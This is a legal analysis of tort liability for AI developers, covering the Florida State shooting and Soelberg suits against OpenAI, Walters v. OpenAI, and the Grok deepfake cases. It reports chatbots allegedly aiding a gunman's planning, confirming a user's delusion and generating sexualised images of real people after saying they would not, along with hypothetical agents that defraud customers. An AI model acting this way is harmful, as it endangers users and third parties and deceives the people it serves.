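The American Law Institute publishes the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Under section 19 of the third edition, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. For example, a man who leaves a loaded gun on a table at a party may be careless because a drunken guest could pick it up.

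Without some limit, this rule would expose many shops to lawsuits, since any car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive dangerously. The commentary to section 19, which the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recommends that judges consider whether the defendant owed a duty of care before sending such claims to a jury. Its examples include eye-catching roadside displays that distract drivers, and shops that sell cars or guns to people who later misuse them. Courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have valid driving licences.

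This makes sense for a shop that meets each customer briefly, because it would have to question many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones. The protection weakens when the seller has a specific warning. A dealer who hands car keys to a visibly drunk customer may be liable for the crash under a rule called negligent entrustment.

Like a car dealer, a chatbot developer serves mostly harmless people and often knows little about them. But a developer that runs its own chatbot continues to deal with users after the sale. Its software can process everything they type, so the developer can respond to warning signs at a fairly low cost per conversation. Judges should therefore hesitate before giving it the same protection as a car dealer. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and run sees none of these conversations, so it is much more like the dealer.

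The law is more reluctant to require someone to prevent a crime that he did nothing to make more likely. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence.

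### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people on the university's campus in Tallahassee. The dead were Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old father of two who worked for the catering company Aramark. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*, prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, with two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and planned to seek the death penalty.

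Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in northern Florida on 10 May 2026 (IBTimes UK, *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*). She alleges that Ikner talked with ChatGPT for months, and that it identified guns in photographs he uploaded and explained how to load and operate them (News4JAX, *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack*, 2026). State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where an attack would claim the most victims. Martin adds in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that, according to the authorities, it also told him an attack could attract more media attention if children were involved.

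Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI was negligent because its product was unable or unwilling to push back harder against Ikner (Waagmeester, 2026, *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*). They also allege that ChatGPT befriended him and encouraged his delusions (Tampa Free Press, *Family Sues OpenAI Over Florida State Shooting, Claiming ChatGPT Helped Plan Massacre*). Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

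OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT had given factual information that was widely available online and had not encouraged or promoted anything illegal. By late September 2026, the company had asked the court to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. By late October, it had asked the court to dismiss three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that it also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on any of these motions.

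How much OpenAI's ignorance of the plan matters depends on what it allegedly did wrong. Ignorance would be a strong defence to a claim that it failed to warn the police, and *Boynton* suggests that Florida courts would be reluctant to impose a duty to warn even on a company that had good reason to be suspicious. If the claim is instead that OpenAI supplied a chatbot that gave tailored advice to a future gunman, *McCain* requires only that OpenAI could foresee that general type of danger. A company that trains its models to refuse to help with violence has clearly foreseen it. The plaintiffs will therefore want to focus on ChatGPT's advice, and OpenAI on the failure to warn.

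The argument that the information was public is mainly about causation. If Ikner could have learned to load a gun in five minutes from a video, a refusal by ChatGPT might have changed nothing. The argument also concerns breach, because refusing to repeat public facts burdens honest users and does little to stop criminals. But it does not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, and it is weaker if the questions formed a pattern. A hunter may ask about ammunition and a student may ask when a building is busy, but someone who asks about both and also discusses how much attention a shooting would get has given a fairly clear warning.

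So a jury might have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have connected the questions. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example about suicide. A user's conversation with one of a developer's models suggests that she is suicidal. A week later, another model on the same website answers a question from her with the heights of tall buildings nearby. He argues that, whichever model she spoke to, what should matter is whether the developer could and should have noticed the earlier signs and stopped all its models from giving her that information.

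### Confirming a delusion: *First County Bank v. OpenAI*

The suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother involves a different kind of help. First County Bank, which sued OpenAI in December 2025 on behalf of her estate, mainly alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. That claim does not depend on whether he could have found information about weapons elsewhere.

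This makes OpenAI's best arguments from the Florida cases much less useful here. A search engine would have shown Soelberg plenty of pages about conspiracies, but it would not have assessed his evidence against his mother and agreed with him. A judge also has less reason to worry that a duty would deprive the public of useful answers, because hardly anyone benefits when a chatbot endorses a psychotic belief.

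However, the precaution could harm some users. Some people who believe a relative is tracking them are right, and a chatbot usually cannot check. A woman whose husband has hidden a tracking device in her car would be badly served by a model that treated her as delusional. A reasonable developer would probably aim for a model that takes such a fear seriously without confirming it, and suggests ways to check it or get help. The case for breach would be strongest if Soelberg's claims were so implausible that a model clearly should not have endorsed them.

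The bank also relies on evidence about how OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan summarises the allegations, several of which also appear in *Raine*. According to the plaintiffs, Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short.

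If true, this would be good evidence of breach, but the bank would still have to prove that the breach caused the killing. OpenAI could argue that another month of tests would not have revealed how the model would behave after months of conversation with one delusional man. And because Soelberg was already ill, the jury would have to consider whether he would have killed his mother without ChatGPT. A separate question is whether his crime was a superseding cause, which would relieve OpenAI of liability.

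The difference between the two cases could narrow as the evidence comes out. If ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions, as his victims' lawyers allege, the Florida claims have the same basis as the bank's. If ChatGPT mostly answered factual questions, the Florida claims are much closer to the ones against shops that courts have rejected.

### Useful answers that help a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main way tort law governs AI developers, partly because courts can adjust it to protect useful answers. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents, and another that makes email so easy to send that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable in either case simply for releasing the model. Strict liability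 for all misuse would produce that result, and he expects virtually every court to reject it.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about suicide. In his example, a user truthfully tells a model that he is a lawyer studying AI liability, and they discuss how a chatbot might respond to a depressed person. The model mentions information that could help someone in the lawyer's position kill himself, such as the height of nearby bridges, and the lawyer later uses it to do so. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, even though the lawyer would not have died without the answer. He contrasts this with a model that actively encourages suicide or confirms a user's delusion that his death would foil a global conspiracy. In those cases, he finds it plausible that the family should recover damages without separate proof of fault.

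The contrast is persuasive because the answers themselves differ. Legal researchers, nurses and novelists have good reasons to discuss suicide with a model, but no user has a comparable interest in a model that urges them to die. If a developer were liable whenever a discussion of suicide led to harm, it would restrict such discussions for all of these professionals.

A developer may still be at fault when a user's request sounds legitimate. Ramakrishnan says that a developer should face possible liability if it gave dangerous information to a user in obvious distress after failing to install readily available monitoring. He makes a similar argument about a user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by claiming that she wants to defend against one. Even if the model was as careful as a reasonable person would have been, the developer may have been careless if it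 had no separate system to detect her real purpose.

He leaves open exactly how far developers should be liable for misuse, but he rejects the view that they should not be liable at all. He attributes that view to some people in the industry, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the general model underneath. But he accepts that courts may often need to dismiss weak claims early, by ruling that there was no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court ruled that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The danger was foreseeable, but the court held that such a duty would burden businesses and the community too much.

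A developer's knowledge of a particular user could change the result. Ramakrishnan suggests that a human programming teacher should rarely be liable for a pupil's later fraud, but perhaps should be if she had a "very strong and particularized reason" to expect it. A developer whose software had flagged a user's messages for violence would be closer to having such a reason. An automated score is weaker evidence than a therapist's judgement, since it may be wrong and a human may never have seen it. But negligence also depends on what the developer should have known, so ignoring its software's warnings would not necessarily protect it from liability.

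### Injuries that negligence law usually ignores

People died in the Florida and Soelberg cases, so nobody disputes that the law recognises that kind of harm. Negligence law may not protect the interests that other victims of AI systems have lost. Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes".

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep his online business profitable, and the agent, without being asked to, defrauds a customer of her savings. Even if the developer never tested the model for a tendency to commit fraud, the customer probably has no claim against the developer under ordinary negligence law, because there is usually no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate report on a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because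 the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the traditional rule with a famous stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. A stranger buys shares because of what the parrot says about the market, and loses money. The trader owes her nothing, even if her loss was foreseeable. The same rule applies to an AI system that talks customers out of their money, although most people would see a large difference between the system and the parrot.

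The law has a similar gap for emotional injury. If a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress, the developer generally has no duty to prevent that distress. Courts make narrow exceptions, such as for someone who was in danger of physical injury or who watched a close relative die. There can also be a gap for false imprisonment. If a shop uses an AI system to detect shoplifters and lock the doors, the system might detain an innocent customer for no good reason. Most courts protect people against deliberate detention but not against detention caused by a firm's carelessness in selling a badly tested system.

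A court could solve these problems by creating broad new duties, but those duties would also apply to many innocent defendants. For example, a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress could make developers liable for retiring old models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users described their reaction as grief. A general duty not to help anyone commit fraud would also apply to the human programming teacher.

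### A duty that borrows from crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan's narrower proposal would have courts require developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. A developer whose agent did such a thing would be liable only if the developer had been careless. In the fraud example, the customer would have to show that the model deceived her in the relevant sense, that she reasonably relied on the deception, and that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.

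He offers several arguments for this change. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and the governments may have regulated less as a result. Courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the old ones fell too far behind ordinary moral views. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. Finally, the developer created the agent and its tendencies, and so is more closely connected to the fraud than a teacher is to a pupil's later crime.

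The best precedent Ramakrishnan cites is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee defrauded a third party, and New York's highest court allowed the victims to sue the bank for negligent supervision even though their loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have similar notice because researchers have already seen leading models behave deceptively in tests.

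The analogy works best when a developer's own tests have revealed the relevant tendency. Otherwise, deception in an artificial test is much less specific than an employee's history. The argument from promises is also indirect, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, because the victims will rarely have relied on those promises. His last argument seems the strongest, since it does not depend on either point.

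### The behavioural malfunction rule

Even a victim whose injury clearly counts has to prove breach, which can be expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if they show that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but would not have to. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

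The proposal extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court allowed an inference of negligence because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people are careful. Some courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer test, which asks whether accidents of that kind ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

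He suggests two main tests for a behavioural malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under an unlawful-conduct test, a model would count as malfunctioning if it acted much like a human agent and did something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human had done it. Under a safety-expectations test, it would count as malfunctioning if it violated a clear expectation held by its user or third parties. He believes both tests would cover a model that encourages a killing, or that confirms a user's clearly delusional belief that a relative wants to murder him.

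The unlawful-conduct test fits the delusion case less well than he suggests. A friend who foolishly agreed that Soelberg's mother was plotting against him would usually have committed no crime or intentional tort, unless the friend meant to cause violence or knew it was practically certain. A court applying the test would therefore have to decide what the model was aiming at, or ignore the mental state that makes the human conduct unlawful. The safety-expectations test avoids that difficulty, though people may disagree about what they expect from a chatbot meant to be both supportive and honest.

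Ramakrishnan also mentions a test of whether the model went against the developer's own specific intentions. By itself, this test would again raise the worry that a firm with detailed safety rules is easier to sue than a firm with none. He partly avoids this problem by including intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have, so a firm could not protect itself simply by writing no rules.

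### Would these changes be enough?

According to Ramakrishnan, most scholars who write about AI liability favour replacing or supplementing negligence with strict liability, vicarious liability or product liability. In 2016, for example, Matthew Scherer proposed that strict liability ordinarily apply to AI systems that a specialist regulator had not certified as safe. Much of this work predates today's general-purpose models, but the complaint that negligence is too hard for plaintiffs to prove has become more serious since.

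An injured person has to identify what a reasonable developer would have done differently, but developers hold most of the evidence and expertise. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the independent testing organisations. Some may still own shares in those companies, and their organisations rely on the companies for access to models. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to find a qualified expert who is willing to testify against a developer. Even a plaintiff who would win may accept a low settlement because the case is slow and uncertain.

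The malfunction rule would give a plaintiff limited help with this. She could reach the jury without an expert, but the developer could then call several engineers to describe how careful it had been, and she would still have to prove causation. The version that requires the developer to prove its own care would help her more, but the developer would then have to pay in some cases where the evidence is evenly balanced.

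Developers can also object that nobody can yet train a model that never behaves badly, so a serious failure may occur even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a significant risk it should have detected or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. The strength of that inference depends on how much carelessness raises the failure rate. Suppose that careful developers' models handle 90% of conversations, and that careless developers' models handle the rest but fail ten times as often per conversation. Careless developers' models would then account for 10 of every 19 failures, or about 53%. If carelessness only tripled the failure rate, their share would be 25%, and inferring negligence from the failure alone would usually be wrong.

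This calculation supports limiting the rule to conduct that reasonable precautions nearly always prevent. A model's repeatedly urging a user to kill someone over several weeks probably qualifies, since the developer had many chances to detect the problem. A single bad sentence in an otherwise sensible conversation is much weaker evidence. Ramakrishnan's rule is most convincing for long conversations like those in the Soelberg case. It would not help the Florida plaintiffs much if they could prove only that the model gave a series of accurate answers.

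### The neighbour case

The woman suffered bodily harm, so the gaps for fraud and distress do not affect her. In version 1, she has a fairly strong claim, because the model repeatedly endorsed a delusion about a real person and the developer could foresee that this might lead to violence. Ramakrishnan's rule would let her reach a jury on breach, though she would still have to show that the man would probably not have attacked her without the model's replies. Her claim is much harder to win in version 2, because the man's request looked like an honest novelist's. A judge might find no duty, or a jury might find no breach, unless the developer had ignored other signs of what he intended. In version 3, the man's talk of getting even was a warning, and the model then produced an unrequested plan to hurt a real person. No honest user needs such an answer, so the reasons for protecting useful information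 hardly apply, and a court that adopted the malfunction rule would probably let a jury infer that the developer had been careless.

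## Can there be an intentional tort if only the user, or only the model, aimed at the harm?

A user who aims at a harm and uses an AI system to cause it commits an intentional tort, just as with any other tool. If only the model's conduct looks deliberate, there is probably no intentional tort under present American law. A model is not a legal person, and perhaps nobody at the firm that trained it wanted the harm or knew it would happen. Scholars have proposed two main ways to fill this gap, but no American court seems to have adopted either for a chatbot.

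### Purpose and substantial certainty

Intent in tort means acting with the purpose of bringing about a result, or knowing that the result is substantially certain to follow. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes the second *Restatement of Torts*, under which a person who knows that a consequence is substantially certain "and still goes ahead" is in the same legal position as one who wanted it.

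In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want her to get hurt. If he merely should have realised what would happen, he was at most careless.

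### Certain that someone will be hurt, but not who

A developer with enough users can be almost certain that its model will contribute to some injury. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year. With 100,000 users, the chance of at least one such injury in a year is about 10%. With ten million users, it is more than 99.99%. If near-certainty that someone will be injured counted as intent, the developer would start committing battery by gaining users, even if it treated each user the same as before.

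The third *Restatement* would avoid this result by limiting substantial certainty to cases in which the defendant knows that the harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area. A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers knows that some workers will be injured, but he does not intend those injuries. Similarly, Sam Altman's estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week and then die would not show that OpenAI intended Adam Raine's death. The estimate also does not measure how many of those conversations contributed to a death.

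This limit is harder to defend than it looks. If a firm mailed a thousand free drink samples across the country, knowing that ten contained a fatal dose of poison, hardly anyone would call the deaths accidental, even though the victims were strangers living far apart. So anonymity cannot be the whole reason why builders and carmakers escape a finding of intent. A better reason is that their work is useful and the risk to each person is small. Courts want to weigh the benefits against the dangers, as negligence law does, and a finding of intent mostly prevents them from doing so.

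If this is the real reason, the limit should protect a developer less when a large share of its model's output is harmful. It should offer almost no protection once a particular person has told the developer what the model is doing to her and the developer has changed nothing.

### When the user aimed at the harm

The easy case is a fraudster who uses a model to clone a grandson's voice and persuade a pensioner to send money. He commits fraud, and the model is his instrument, as the telephone is. This is true even though the model wrote a more persuasive script than he could have.

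In defamation, the required state of mind depends on the victim. A public figure in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice whenever someone writes a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. They would expect other users to take reasonable steps to check a model's output about a person before publishing it. That duty would shrink as models become more reliable.

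Supplying the tool does not by itself make the developer an intentional wrongdoer, but a firm that knowingly helps with a particular tort can be liable for aiding and abetting it.

### When only the model's conduct looks deliberate

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that hires a hitman, which would be an intentional tort if a human did it. If neither the user nor the developer wanted a killing, neither had the necessary intent, though the victim's family can still sue the hitman. Fraud leaves a bigger gap in liability, because the model can tell the lie itself and there may be no human wrongdoer.

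In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the model's conduct resembled defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it told him that the suit accused Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Walters was not a party to the suit and nobody had accused him of either offense. The court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without giving reasons, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

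She held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a statement of fact. She also held that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that the company was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reply that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". If it were, she reasoned, OpenAI would have to pay for every error ChatGPT made, however careful the company was, which would be strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to show actual malice, and he could not. Finally, she held that he had suffered no loss, which he admitted at his deposition, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025).

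The ruling on negligence follows the same logic as the limit on substantial certainty. OpenAI knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false, but it did not know that this one was. The result might have been different if Walters had written to the company about the accusation and ChatGPT had kept repeating it, since OpenAI would then have known that this particular claim about him was false.

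The ABA Journal reported that Cason cited OpenAI's warnings to users and its own expert's opinion that the company led the industry in reducing errors. That opinion is a weaker part of the reasoning, because leading an industry is good evidence of care only if the industry is reasonably careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. In the OpenAI case, the only reader also saw through the error and the plaintiff lost nothing, so it is a poor test of what happens when someone loses a job because of a false answer.

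### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin used Walters's suit as an example while it was still pending. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, because today's models do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intent, a firm could escape it by giving a human's work to a machine. They think courts should ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the model took reasonable care. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Under their approach, its makers would have to choose training data carefully, test for false accusations, filter them, and fix new problems as they appear.

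Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why courts ever consider a speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how others would take them. Without that protection, Justice Kagan wrote, people might censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit or prosecution. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the same protection to a model, because it has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued.

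But the developer can fear lawsuits and train its model accordingly. If any careless error about a politician could cost the firm money, the model might soon refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose a source of information. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse a speaker who defames someone with actual malice just because an audience wants to listen. This does not fully answer the objection, because the actual malice rule already protects honest mistakes, partly for the audience's benefit, and the dispute is about whether a chatbot's audience should benefit from the same protection.

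Walters would have lost under their approach too, since Cason found no negligence. Their rule would help a public figure who could prove that a developer had been careless but could not prove that it knew or suspected the truth.

They also propose that courts presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of what they do. This goes much further than the *Restatement* passage they rely on, because foreseeability is the usual test for negligence, while substantial certainty requires actual knowledge. If a court applied the presumption to Walters's case, the false accusation might count as an intentional lie, even though OpenAI was not even negligent under the reasonableness standard. Their discussion of defamation uses only the reasonableness standard, which seems the better choice.

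Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that this approach defines intent too narrowly, because legal intent has never depended only on what someone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court enforced it because he had appeared serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. So Gervais and Nay would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the humans or firms behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

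Their examples are less helpful for torts than for contracts. The court in *Lucy* protected a buyer who had relied on appearances, while the intent requirement in battery separates attackers from people who are clumsy. Courts also usually attribute intent to a corporation based on what some of its employees knew or wanted, and with an AI agent there may be no such employee. Still, the two pairs of scholars disagree less than it seems, since both would hold a person or firm responsible for the model.

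Ayres and Balkin add the principle that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Suppose a car salesman lies to a customer about a car's accident history. The dealership normally has to pay, even if it hired and supervised him carefully. If a chatbot gives the same false information and the dealership only has to show that it took reasonable care, the customer may get nothing. To treat the two customers equally, a court would have to hold the dealership liable without fault.

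### Making the firm answer for the model's "torts"

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for torts that an employee commits in the course of the job, whether or not the employer did anything wrong. Several scholars, including Anat Lior in a 2020 article, would apply a similar rule to the users and developers of AI systems. Ramakrishnan thinks such a rule has an advantage, because many victims of fraud or false imprisonment by AI agents now get nothing under negligence law and would be compensated. Unlike Ayres and Balkin, he sees little difficulty in saying that an AI agent can intend something. In his view, an agent that can pursue ends in the service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. But he rejects vicarious liability as the main rule for developers.

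One of his objections is that the harm may fall outside the scope of the agent's job. An employer is not normally liable for what an employee does on an independent course that serves none of the employer's purposes. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy party supplies, and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Treating that fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch the doctrine a long way. The doctrine is even harder to apply to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. If the trainee later commits a tort while working for someone else, he is not acting as the charity's agent.

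Victims of human employees face the same limit, so this objection does not show that AI agents need a different rule. But victims can sue a dishonest employee personally, whereas they cannot sue an AI agent, which has no money anyway. A court that applied the employment rule to AI agents might therefore have good reason to let more victims recover under it.

Ramakrishnan also objects that there is often no baseline for deciding whether a model was "negligent". One could compare an AI system's diagnoses with those of competent doctors, but if most of those doctors use the same system, its error rate will be nearly the same as theirs and it can never fall below the standard. A baseline is even harder to find for general-purpose models. If an AI assistant that runs a house malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no obvious group of people who do the same job to compare it with, and no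 principled way to choose a group of other AI systems.

This is a strong argument against vicarious liability for a model's carelessness. It has little force against vicarious liability for fraud or battery, as Ramakrishnan accepts, because a court does not need an average error rate to decide that someone set out to deceive a customer. The court does need a way to tell what the model was aiming at, which is difficult.

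Another example shows why he wants courts to look at the developer's conduct. A user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly tells him it is. If the model made the answer up, one might call it negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database that the developer had connected to it, the model may have behaved reasonably. The user is just as ill in both cases, and it would be odd if a bad choice of database helped the developer avoid liability.

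His last main objection is that vicarious liability would not cover firms in the supply chain that are not plausibly the model's employer. A testing company may have failed badly to check whether a model commits fraud, or a data supplier may have provided the material that taught it to. A cloud company may have kept supplying computing power despite strong evidence that the model was wrongly detaining people.

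That shows vicarious liability is not enough on its own, but a court could combine it with negligence. Whether a careful firm should pay when its model commits fraud remains in dispute. Ramakrishnan's own proposal, a duty of care modelled on crimes and intentional torts, would require proof that the developer was careless. The case for liability without such proof is strongest against a business that uses an agent for profit, like the car dealership, because it acts as an employer does. The case is weakest against the developer of a freely downloadable model, who neither directs the agent nor earns anything from its work.

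### *St. Clair v. xAI*: users asked and the model obliged

The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, involve users who acted deliberately and a developer whose state of mind is in dispute. Users of the social network X could tag Grok under someone's photograph with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would publicly reply with the edited picture. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that image generation opened to all X users in December 2025 and that xAI restricted it on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days up to the restriction (Fortune, 2026), or roughly 190 a minute.

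Each user who typed such a request aimed to produce a humiliating picture of a real person, and may be liable for invading her privacy or deliberately causing her distress. But there were a great many such users, and identifying and suing them would take a lot of work. Calling Grok their instrument is also only partly right, because Grok posted the picture as well as making it, whereas ordinary photo-editing software leaves publication to the user.

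Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026 over Grok deepfakes of her. One was altered from a photograph taken when she was 14, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Her claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect, defective marketing, negligence and unjust enrichment (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). None of these requires proof that xAI intended to hurt her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has also called the company a public nuisance, meaning a source of harm to the general public (KEYT).

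Her allegations nevertheless come closer to substantial certainty than those in the other chatbot cases. She says she alerted xAI to the images, that Grok replied that it would not use or alter her pictures without her consent, and that more images followed (TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*). Grok's reply does not prove that any human at xAI knew about her, but her complaints to the company might, if someone read them. xAI would then have known about a particular victim, and another image was very likely while users kept making requests and the system stayed unchanged.

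The scale of the problem also weakens xAI's best answer, the usual one that harmful uses are a tiny fraction of the total. A *New York Times* review estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised pictures of women. However, Musk said a day before the suit that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. If he honestly believed that, it would count against any claim that he knew of such images of children, but it would not bear on whether he knew of the pictures of adults.

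So far the courts have mostly considered where the case should be heard. xAI moved it to federal court, where a judge denied St. Clair's request for immediate orders against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). xAI had also sued her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms of service by suing in New York, a move her side called "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*). The New York judge ordered a transfer to Texas. In the latest reported ruling, in July 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled on whether xAI is liable to her.

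On 28 September 2026, a federal judge in California declined to pause a proposed class action against xAI or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The suit includes claims for defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). A similar distress claim failed in *Garcia*, partly because the conduct was directed at the son rather than the mother who sued. The Grok plaintiffs do not have that problem, since the pictures are of them, but they still have to prove xAI's intent or recklessness.

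### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. These damages can make a company's own state of mind matter in tort suits, even under strict liability, where it is otherwise irrelevant. They are generally not available for breach of contract. In California, a plaintiff can win them by proving, for example, the kind of conscious disregard for safety alleged in *Raine*. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind, or have authorised or approved the conduct.

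Knowledge that somebody will be hurt matters much more for punitive damages than it does for intent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a 13-year-old boy was badly burned when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a crash. Ford's managers had never heard of him, so they could hardly have intended to burn him. But they knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and they knew that improvements would cost a few dollars a car. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury to the public.

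Plaintiffs in AI cases therefore try to show a history of decisions by senior people. The amended complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI knowingly weakened its rules on self-harm, and the bank suing over the death of Soelberg's mother alleges that Altman overruled his safety staff. St. Clair, who is seeking punitive damages according to Storyboard18, alleges that xAI chose to "willfully turn a blind eye" to sexual exploitation. Another proposed class action, filed in California in August 2026, alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to make sexually exploitative images and then uses them to train it further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If proven, that last allegation would be much stronger evidence than a slow response to complaints, because it would show a company making use of the harm.

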